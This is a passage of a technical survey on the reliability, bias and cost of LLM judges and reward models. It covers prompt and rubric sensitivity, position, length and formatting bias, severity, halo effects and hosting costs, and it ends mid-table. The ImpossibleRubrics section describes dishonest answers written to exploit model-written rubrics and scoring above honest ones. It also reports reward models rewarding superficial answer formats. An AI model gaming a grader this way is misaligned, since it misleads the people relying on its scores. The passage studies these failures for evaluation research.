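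The order of the criteria can also matter. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with each rubric as written, with its criteria in reverse order, and paraphrased. Agreement with human scores shifted more for methods that put the raw rubric in the prompt than for one that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification and later adjusted the spread of the scores. Adding structure does not always help. In Zheng, Yang and colleagues' test with plans for eight people, a rubric with fixed weights cut Gemini's variance across versions from 1.57 to 0.82, but a checklist of yes-or-no items raised it to 2.22.

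The output format determines whether a program can read the verdict. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models for verdicts in four formats. Most could include a JSON object in their reply, but only a few consistently returned only that object. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket or put stray spaces in the verdict, so Biskupski and Kleber made the program that extracts verdicts more tolerant of errors. They also found that the best of five prompt designs depended heavily on the model, so a prompt tuned for one judge may work poorly for its replacement.

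### Does training reduce sensitivity?

Training a scorer on a single template could make it less sensitive to wording, because when every example carries the same instructions, the model has to learn the standard from the labels. But the same training could also make it fail on an unfamiliar template or ignore new criteria.

Some indirect evidence for the benefit comes from a task unrelated to judging. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used one template to train 12 models to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. It then tested them on prompts that rephrased the request as a question, put its details in JSON, or added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Every trained model's results varied less across these versions than its untrained counterpart's, and even its worst result was better than the untrained model's best. Judging involves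 far more interpretation than drawing numbers, so this shows only that training on one template does not necessarily make a model sensitive to changes in the prompt.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early trained judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on one another's tasks. JudgeLM scored 82.4% on its own pairwise test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. Prometheus, trained to grade single responses, scored 24.6% on the same test when asked to compare two responses, and 54.2% when it graded each one separately and a program compared the grades.

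New criteria often had no effect. When Huang and colleagues told Auto-J to look for factual errors in answers to questions, it was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% under its usual prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their trained format even when told to explain before deciding. Huang and colleagues concluded that such judges had become "task-specific classifiers". To check this, they trained two versions of the chat model Vicuna on JudgeLM's task. The version that wrote its verdicts as text scored 82.4%, almost the same as the 82.2% scored by the version that output only a category.

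Their claim that Auto-J had lost its general ability to understand instructions is overstated, since a prompt about safety raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%. The four judges also date from 2023. Prometheus 2, from 2024, was meant to accept custom criteria, but Biskupski and Kleber got unexpected results with every prompt they wrote for it and went back to its developers' template.

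A scorer that ignores its instructions looks perfectly stable when they are reworded, so a team also needs to test whether scores change when the criteria change. It can run both tests by scoring the same replies under "state the refund policy correctly", a rewording of that instruction, and a different criterion, such as "do not contradict the refund policy".

Newer training methods give the model more practice with changing criteria. Yu and colleagues' Huawei scorer became better at applying a separate rubric for each task, so training doesn't have to make a model ignore its rubric. Its accuracy measures how well it applies the rubric it gets, but not whether it would apply a reworded one in the same way. The standard template in Liang and colleagues' ConsistRM tells the model to write two to four criteria of its own before comparing the responses. This reduces the influence of the user's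 wording, but the criteria can change between runs.

Reward models are also sensitive to the wording of the material they score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench's questions and answers, such as paraphrases, typos and different formatting. None of the changes should have affected which response was better. Accuracy fell substantially for both kinds of reward model they tested, seven scalar and three generative. On maths, swapping the formats in which the right and wrong solutions presented their final answers could cut one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to recognise the format that correct solutions used in the benchmark.

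Wu and colleagues then trained a scalar model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the difficult chat questions, the average loss of accuracy fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Most of the improvement was on changes the model hadn't been trained on, since the loss from paraphrasing only fell from 6.6 to 6.4 points. But accuracy on the original questions dropped from 70.6% to 66.4%.

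The text around an answer can affect scores even more. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs from an ethics dataset. They scored between 0.417 and 0.585 when the same yes-or-no question preceded every item, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with an instruction that matched the task. The difference isn't due to prompt sensitivity alone, because the new instruction also told the models more about what to judge. Still, a test using only the first template would have suggested that the models were close to guessing.

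### Rubrics written by a model

Many teams have a model write the rubric, often a new one for each question. If the pipeline regenerates the rubrics on every run, the criteria change without anyone editing the prompt. Two chatbot versions might then get different scores because the grader used different rubrics.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, measured how much scores depend on the rubric used. Each task demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence doesn't give that probability and includes no trials of preventing infection. A rubric from Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 under this rubric, while an honest answer that no probability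 could be given scored 36.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics from the same prompt for each of 45 difficult tasks. In 27 of the tasks, some of the six rubrics scored a dishonest answer at least as high as the honest one, while others scored the honest answer higher. With three rubrics per task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had mixed results in 12 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7, though having fewer rubrics also leaves fewer chances for them to disagree.

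Both the rubric and the dishonest answer changed between draws, because another model wrote a new answer to exploit each rubric. When Qin and colleagues repeated the process under identical conditions, the result still changed for 3 of 22 tasks. They had picked the 45 tasks because rubrics for them often failed, so results on ordinary questions would probably vary less.

Similar totals can hide this variation. On 20 of the tasks, three sets of rubrics from GPT-5.6-sol failed 7, 7 and 6 times, but three tasks changed their result between sets.

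The way a model writes its rubric also affects its accuracy. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench. It scored 55.6% with no rubric, 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% when it had seen sample responses before writing them. A method that repeatedly split broad criteria and removed misleading or redundant ones reached 73.3%. This 30-point spread, with the same judge and answers, is larger than most differences between judges.

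A team that uses an LLM judge can avoid generating a new rubric for each judgment by having a model write each rubric once, then checking and storing it. This is harder with generative reward models such as RightDiff and ConsistRM, which write their criteria as part of each judgment, so the criteria repeat only if the whole output does.

### What to freeze and record

Scores from different dates or teams are comparable only if the requests to the judge were built the same way and its replies were parsed the same way.

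| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Template | A small edit changes verdicts, or quietly changes the standard |
| Rubric text, including every machine-written rubric | The same answer faces different criteria |
| System prompt | Background instructions change although the visible prompt does not |
| Parser | The same reply yields a different score, or none |
| Client version | The software that sends the request changes a default setting or the way it packages the prompt |

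The parser is easy to overlook, but it can change the reported score. If a judge's readable scores average 7.0 and 3% of its replies are malformed, skipping the malformed replies gives an average of 7.0, while counting them as zero gives 6.79. A client update can also distort scores, so it is safest to record the complete request as sent and the raw reply. A trained scorer should use its developers' template by default, and any change to the template requires a new check against human labels.

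Freezing the prompt makes scores comparable, but they still depend on one choice of wording. A team can measure how much the wording matters by scoring a sample of answers under several wordings, then repeating one of them exactly for comparison. *PReMISE* (2026) has a model reword each rubric definition, with instructions to keep its exact meaning and neither add nor remove requirements. A person should still check the reworded definitions.

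Combining wordings may also improve the scores. In Subasic and colleagues' tests on three datasets, the default wording's scores had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.49 with human ratings, and averaging five wordings raised it to 0.54 or 0.55. Keeping only the items on which more than half of the wordings agreed raised the correlation to as much as 0.63, but excluded the hard cases. Adding those cases back with an average score beat plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. They did not compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording, so some of the gain may come from repetition alone.

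## Systematic bias that repetition does not remove

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in a judge's score but leaves its bias, b, unchanged. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs, s̄, has an expected squared error of

E[(s̄ − q)²] = b² + σ²/n

If a judge scores an answer half a point above q, the grade it deserves (b = 0.5), and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for one run and 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 for the average of ten. No number of runs brings it below 0.25. At four runs the noise and bias terms are equal, and with more runs most of the error is bias.

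Researchers usually measure a judge's bias by changing something that shouldn't affect its verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated this method and listed 12 biases to test, including position, length and a judge's preference for its own answers.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. This rate mixes bias with noise, because a judge that guesses also changes its verdicts. A separate measure is how often the first response shown wins across both orders, which should be half the time for an unbiased judge if there are no ties.

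Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured both. They tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used one pairwise prompt at temperature 0 and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. To measure test-retest reliability, they had 17 of the models repeat the comparisons three to five times with caching disabled.

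Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. No other judge had both a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10. High reliability doesn't require bias, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.958 and a bias of 0.004.

The two high bias figures don't fit the paper's formula, which measures how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%. Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Even if the first slot had won both times on all of those pairs, its share of wins would be only 59.5%, a bias of 0.095. Ties or a different scale may explain the discrepancy. The 18.9% flip rate still supports the same conclusion, because Qwen almost never changed its verdict on a rerun with the order unchanged.

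MiniMax M2.7 had a similar flip rate, 18.1%, but a bias of only 0.020 and a reliability of 0.888. Its flips apparently went in both directions, so more runs would remove many of them, whereas rerunning Qwen in one order would not remove its bias.

Harder material made most judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

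Judging every pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but the benefit depends on how conflicting verdicts are handled. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias on five judges. One method judges each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 63.5% to 68.2%. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a test in which one response is clearly better but the other looks more appealing. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, including on some pairs that a single verdict would have got right.

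Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap gave the best MT-Bench results, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, up from 58.0%. But the same combination cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning was the safest change because it didn't lower any judge's score on either test.

### Agreement with people

A judge matches some human labels by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, although it agreed with people on 84.9% of comparisons. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

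Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench probably comes from judges picking a winner in comparisons that people called ties. Norman and colleagues' raw figure leaves out those comparisons, but kappa apparently includes them. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap. They put it at about one-third, and correcting for that alone would turn 84.9% raw agreement into a kappa of 1 − 0.151/0.667 = 0.77.

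A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so small differences changed the order on MT-Bench.

### Length and formatting

Length bias is a preference for longer responses even when they are no better. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether current judges have it. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found a correlation of less than 0.011 between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two responses. Soumik found a strong preference for longer responses in three of the same models and a slight preference for shorter ones in another.

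Soumik used 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The correct verdict was a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. For example, a judge that chose the longer response 30 times, the shorter one 8 times and a tie 12 times would score (30 − 8)/50 = 0.44.

| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary pairs | Bias score, expanded pairs |
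|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of answer pairs. Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in quality as well as length, and quality probably decided most verdicts. A bias that matters only in close cases would hardly affect the correlation. Soumik's pairs differed in little except length, so they reveal the bias but exaggerate how often it would matter.

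Both measures have weaknesses. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is unbiased. Some of Soumik's expanded answers may have been clearer than the originals, and no human raters compared the two versions. In a separate check where the longer answer was more complete, each of the five judges preferred it at least 88% of the time.

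*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested a more harmful case, in which length and quality conflict. It used a model to lengthen the worse response in each pair and shorten the better one, then measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. That share was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.5% for o4-mini. Together with Soumik's results, these figures make it unlikely that length bias has disappeared, though the bias clearly depends on the model.

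Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. When two answers had the same content but only one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text), four judges strongly favored the formatted version, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise human figure, but the difference is large. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49.

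### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses or those of a model from the same family. It is hard to measure because those responses may really be better. The bias is how much more often the judge prefers them than people or unrelated judges do on the same pairs. If a Gemini judge prefers Gemini's answers to Claude's 60% of the time, and people do too, there is no sign of self-preference.

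Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers and found that the judges didn't consistently favor answers from their own model family. GPT-4o and Llama had written none of the answers, so the test could not measure their self-preference. Soumik later added 100 pairs that covered all five judges, but published those scores with the data, not in the paper. Even these pairs can't fully separate self-preference from a preference for better answers. There is too little evidence to give a typical figure for self-preference in current judges.

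### Severity

A judge's severity is how harshly it grades on average. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 essay-scoring study, measured it on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Twelve judges scored each essay three times. The study's author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any data.

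| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge differed by 219 points, yet all 12 correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, since subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged. A team that chose between Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by correlation would see no difference, although the two models' scores for the same essays differ by 149 points on average.

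Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it.

Even unlimited runs would remove only about 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's squared error, if this judge was as noisy as the average one. Its typical error after three runs was 243 points, or about 59,000 when squared. Its severity of 189 points accounts for about 35,700 of that, and run-to-run noise for about 600. Most of the rest is disagreement with people about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores.

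Averaging several judges helps only where their biases differ. Eleven of the 12 judges scored lower than humans did, so a panel of all 12 would still score 88 points too low on average.

Calibration against human scores works better. When Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points. The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite scored them. Calibration cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite human scores below 600.

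A single correction isn't enough, partly because a judge's severity can depend on the quality of the work. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. On the third set there was no such pattern, and on the fourth they were harsher on weak essays. A team would need to check for this on its own material before applying the same correction to every score.

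### Halo

In a halo effect, one overall impression affects every sub-score. A judge influenced by the courteous tone of the refund reply might also give it too many points for following the policy. Good replies are often good in several ways, so a high correlation between sub-scores isn't enough to show a halo effect. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty from the sub-scores, then measured the correlation between the residuals.

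On the Brazilian essays, this correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges, with a mean of 0.26. The planned comparison was with people who had scored English essays, for whom it was 0.15. By that comparison, the judges showed a stronger halo effect than people.

The result reversed when Sunkavalli had judges and people score the same English essays on the same criteria. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Including the judges in the statistical model had also raised the human figures. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and it remains unclear whether judges are worse than people.

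Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the halo effect but takes five calls instead of one. For six inexpensive judges, it lowered the median halo effect from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

### What trained scorers inherit

Training on preferences rewards a generative reward model for using any feature that predicts the labels. If people chose the longer answer in most training pairs, the model can learn to score longer answers higher, even if people chose them for other reasons. A model trained on a teacher's critiques can also learn the teacher's biases.

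Developers sometimes acknowledge systematic bias without measuring it. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques of generated images, and warns that it inherits its annotators' tastes and its teacher's blind spots, such as culturally specific aesthetics. Its developers had not done a full bias audit. They also call the teacher an upper bound on the model's quality, but this isn't true in general; Zhang and colleagues' small maths scorer is a counterexample.

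Some of a reward model's bias comes from the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained scalar reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love".

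More training data narrowed this gap, and about 100,000 preference pairs nearly closed it. But even with that much data, models based on Qwen still differed from the others, and another group's models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. Generative reward models also start from pretrained models, so they probably inherit similar leanings, but Christian and colleagues didn't test any.

Some trained judges are more easily biased than large general-purpose models, but the difference may have little to do with training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured how often adding one of 12 biases made a correct verdict wrong. The average rate was 10–12% for four large general models, but 32% for JudgeLM, 39% for Auto-J and 42% for Prometheus 2. These three trained judges are also older and smaller than the general models. Selene, a newer trained judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a lower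 rate than Llama itself (23.9% compared with 31.6%).

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared more trained judges with their starting models. Their test, SAGE, shows each judge pairs of answers in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts, which can come from position bias or noise. On pairs of similar quality, the rates were:

| Trained judge | Starting model | After training |
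|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |

M-Prometheus 3B also improved. Feng and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM 3B's decline to biases in its training data, which they think the 7B version was large enough to overcome, but they didn't test this by retraining either model on cleaner data. Liang and colleagues' ConsistRM also became less sensitive to order.

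Training can target bias directly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reject extra wrong answers that GPT-4o had written to be unusually long, confident or well formatted. The share of correct verdicts that bias could overturn fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the extra answers. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 49.7% with the extra answers and 53.4% without them, so adding them may have made the model somewhat worse at judging.

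The judge model may also have learned to penalize features such as length and confidence instead of ignoring them. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% on the original pairs to 77.4% after the researchers added these features, which were usually in the worse response. A judge that marked down long or confident answers would therefore do well on this test, but it might also mark down a reply that was long for a good reason.

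None of these studies measured severity or halo in a generative reward model. Training on human scores should bring a model's average score closer to the human average, at least on similar material, but training only on which response is better gives the model no average to match. JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores, so it would probably learn GPT-4's severity too.

### When human labels are inconsistent

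Human labels contain errors too, so a judge that departs from them may not be biased. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions and found contradictory verdicts on 14.5% of pairs with clear differences in quality and 33.2% of pairs with small ones. On the full set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 7.2% and 25.0%, and rates for the other 12 general models were as high as 27.9% and 57.3%.

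For the human figures, however, a different student judged each order, so a contradiction could simply mean that two people had different tastes. Each model judged both orders itself. The figures therefore don't show that Gemini is more consistent than a single careful person.

A consistency test also can't replace human labels. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, because it would never contradict itself when the order of the answers changed. Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 general models, those with fewer contradictions made fewer errors on RewardBench 2, but that correlation wouldn't identify a judge with this length bias.

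Random errors in human labels mostly average out when measuring a judge's severity. If the human scores in the Brazilian study were each off by 100 points in a random direction, their average over 977 essays would typically be off by about 3 points. The 219-point difference between judges doesn't depend on the human scores, because all the judges graded the same essays. Tests that swap the order of answers or change only the formatting don't need human labels either.

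Errors that annotators share are more serious than individual ones. If annotators prefer long answers, a judge with the same preference agrees with them more often and looks less biased. Collecting more labels from the same kind of annotator would not remove this shared preference, just as rerunning a biased judge does not remove its bias. The Brazilian scores also came from practice-essay websites that didn't identify the graders, so it is uncertain how far each judge was from a proper exam standard.

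## What scoring costs at high volume

Taking several votes, judging each pair in both orders and scoring every criterion separately can all improve an LLM judge's scores, but each adds model calls. The extra cost hardly matters for fifty answers a day, but at a million a month a team may choose its scorer because of it.

### Hosted judges

Providers charge for each token a model reads and several times as much for each token it writes. The cost of one item is

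cost = votes × orders × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The number of orders is 1 for pointwise scoring and 2 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Hidden reasoning counts as output, so a one-letter verdict can be expensive if the judge reasons first.

Suppose the team in the refund example grades one million replies a month. Each 2,000-token prompt contains 1,500 tokens of instructions, rubric and refund policy, which never change, and 500 tokens for the customer's message and the reply. The judge writes either a bare verdict of 10 tokens or an assessment of 500. GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the companies' price pages from late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Each assessment costs $0.004 for input and $0.005 for output, so a million cost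 $9,000 a month.

Two discounts reduce these costs. Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. They also offer prompt caching, in which the provider stores its processing of the unchanging part of the prompt and charges less to reuse it. GPT-6.2 Sol's cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2. Storing the text costs extra, but at Anthropic's usual rates a single reuse recovers the charge. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, 0.1 times to reuse it, so sending the same text twice costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of 2 times.

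The discounts can be combined. For a million replies, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost:

| Output per reply | Standard | Batch | Batch and caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | $4,100 | $2,050 | $625 |
| Eight verdicts | $32,800 | $16,400 | $5,000 |
| One assessment | $9,000 | $4,500 | $3,075 |
| Eight assessments | $72,000 | $36,000 | $24,600 |

The last column slightly understates the cost because it leaves out the storage charge and assumes that every request uses the cached text. Caching saves about 70% of the batch price for a verdict but only 32% for an assessment, because it doesn't lower the price of output. With Sonnet 5.5, whose cached input costs twice as much, the column would range from $700 for one verdict to $3,150 for one assessment.

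The table assumes eight separate calls for eight votes. Some interfaces can return several answers to one call and charge for the input only once. If output makes up a share s of the cost of a single call, k votes then cost

1 + (k − 1) × s

times as much as one. For the assessment at standard prices, s is 5/9, so eight votes cost 4.9 times as much as one, or $44,000 instead of $72,000.

The choice of model affects cost more than either discount. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, costs $0.10 and $0.50. At standard prices, a million assessments cost $36,000 with Astra and $450 with Luna.

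### Held weights

A team that runs its own scorer pays for machines and for the work of setting the scorer up:

cost per item = hardware cost per hour / items per hour + fixed cost / total items

The fixed cost of a trained scorer covers labels, training and upkeep. Whoever trains the scorer usually has to run it too. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so a new team can't train an OpenAI model as a judge.

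*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes timings that give a realistic running cost. Rubric-RM-8B, a generative reward model that writes an assessment against a rubric, judged 1,628 prompts five times each on eight GPUs in about 19 minutes, a rate of about 26,000 judgments an hour. It wrote an average of 616 tokens per judgment. Assuming each GPU rents for $2 an hour, a million judgments cost about $620.

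That price depends on keeping the GPUs busy. A million judgments take 39 hours, about 5% of a month, and a team that rented the eight GPUs for the whole month would pay about $11,700 for the same scores. The price also depends on the serving software. On a larger set of prompts, the same model took 39 minutes with vLLM and more than ten hours with ordinary PyTorch code. If the team needs identical scores on every run, the judgments take longer.

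### Break-even volume

Training a scorer pays off once the savings on each item add up to the fixed cost:

break-even volume = fixed cost / (hosted cost per item − held cost per item)

Suppose training and setting up a scorer costs $20,000 more than setting up a hosted judge. Suppose also that the hosted judge costs $0.00156 per item and the trained scorer $0.000195, figures taken from a monitor that sends only some items to a strong judge. The trained scorer then saves $0.001365 per item and recovers the extra $20,000 after about 14.7 million items, or nearly 15 months at a million items a month.

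| Change | Hosted cost | Held cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00156 | $0.000195 | 14.7 million |
| Fixed cost of $2,000 | $0.00156 | $0.000195 | 1.5 million |
| Trained scorer writes long reasoning | $0.00156 | $0.000975 | 34.2 million |
| Trained scorer votes eight times | $0.00156 | $0.00156 | Never |
| Hosted price falls by 80% | $0.000312 | $0.000195 | 171 million |

The third row assumes that long reasoning makes each item five times as expensive. This roughly matches Yuan and colleagues' timings, in which a judgment of 616 tokens took about five times as much GPU time as one of 50 tokens. The fourth row assumes that eight votes cost eight times as much as one, which makes the trained scorer cost exactly as much as the hosted judge.

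In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. GPT-6 Luna later cost less than half the reduced price. A team that had trained a scorer in June to replace GPT-5.6 Luna could have lost most of its expected savings within weeks.

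Upkeep also delays the break-even point. At a million items a month, the trained scorer in the first row saves $1,365 a month. If it costs $500 a month to maintain, the team needs about 23 months to recover the $20,000. If maintenance takes 14 hours a month from an engineer who costs $100 an hour, it uses up the whole saving and the team never breaks even.

### Does the judge need to write so much?

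Long assessments account for most of the running cost of many generative reward models, so several groups have tried to shorten them. Yuan and colleagues' LatentGRM replaces the text with a shorter series of internal steps. At each step, it feeds back a weighted average of the ten most likely tokens, rather than the single token an ordinary model would pick, so one step can hold more information than one word. It learns from 35,612 written assessments, with each step standing for about eight tokens. The only text it writes is which response is better.

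On four sets of test pairs, with five votes each, LatentGRM needed about one-ninth as many steps as Rubric-RM and ran 6.1 to 7.0 times faster. When Yuan and colleagues forced both models to produce exactly 50 steps, the times were almost equal, so the speedup comes from taking fewer steps. Averaged over eight test sets, LatentGRM scored 69.0% and Rubric-RM 68.1%. Both models received a rubric from another 8-billion-parameter model, and the timings leave out the time spent writing it, which would matter to a team that needs a new rubric for every question.

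The drawback is that nobody can read LatentGRM's internal steps directly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text, and it recovered the verdicts on individual criteria almost perfectly. But they tested it on steps derived from existing written assessments, so how well it explains LatentGRM's own judgments is less certain.

A simpler comparison in the same paper raises doubts about whether the assessments were worth writing at all. Yuan and colleagues trained a third judge on the same data to give only a verdict. These are the averages over four test sets:

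| Judge, all built on Qwen3-8B | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Rubric-RM, written assessment | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| LatentGRM | 70.4% | 73.5% |

With one vote, the judge that wrote only a verdict was more accurate than Rubric-RM, which wrote hundreds of tokens. With five votes, they were about equally accurate. Written assessments helped on the difficult chat questions, though, where Rubric-RM scored 70.5% with five votes and the verdict-only judge scored 67.4%.

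Reasoning was worth much more in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This trained model first predicts A or B as a single token. If it seems unsure, it goes on to reason in writing and gives a new verdict. It uses two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B:

C = |p(A) − p(B)|

The other measure falls when the model gives too much probability to tokens that are not verdicts. The model reasons only if both measures are below their averages for correct training examples.

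The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench when it always stopped after one token, and 84.2% when it always reasoned. Choosing between the two gave 84.3% with 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning. Two differences probably help explain why reasoning added so much more here than it did for Yuan and colleagues' judge. These tests include maths and coding problems, and this model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning for leading to correct verdicts, whereas Yuan and colleagues' judge had only learned to imitate existing assessments.

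The model stopped after one token in 38.9% of cases. Of those 5,687 one-token verdicts, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of them. Stopping early reduced token use by 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on the harder JudgeBench. A team comparing two similar versions of a chatbot would probably also have many close cases and save few tokens.

### Smaller models

Scoring costs are especially high in reinforcement learning, where a scorer may have to check every answer against several criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 study, Xie, Zhao and colleagues replaced a generative judge with a probe, a small linear classifier trained to predict from a language model's internal state whether an answer met a criterion. They gave the 1.7-billion-parameter language model a question, an answer and one criterion at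 a time, and left its weights unchanged. The probe wrote no text, so it is closer to a scalar reward model than to a generative one.

The rival was an untrained 8-billion-parameter model that generated a verdict on each criterion. Xie and colleagues used each scorer to train the same model to answer science questions:

| | 1.7B probe | 8B generative judge |
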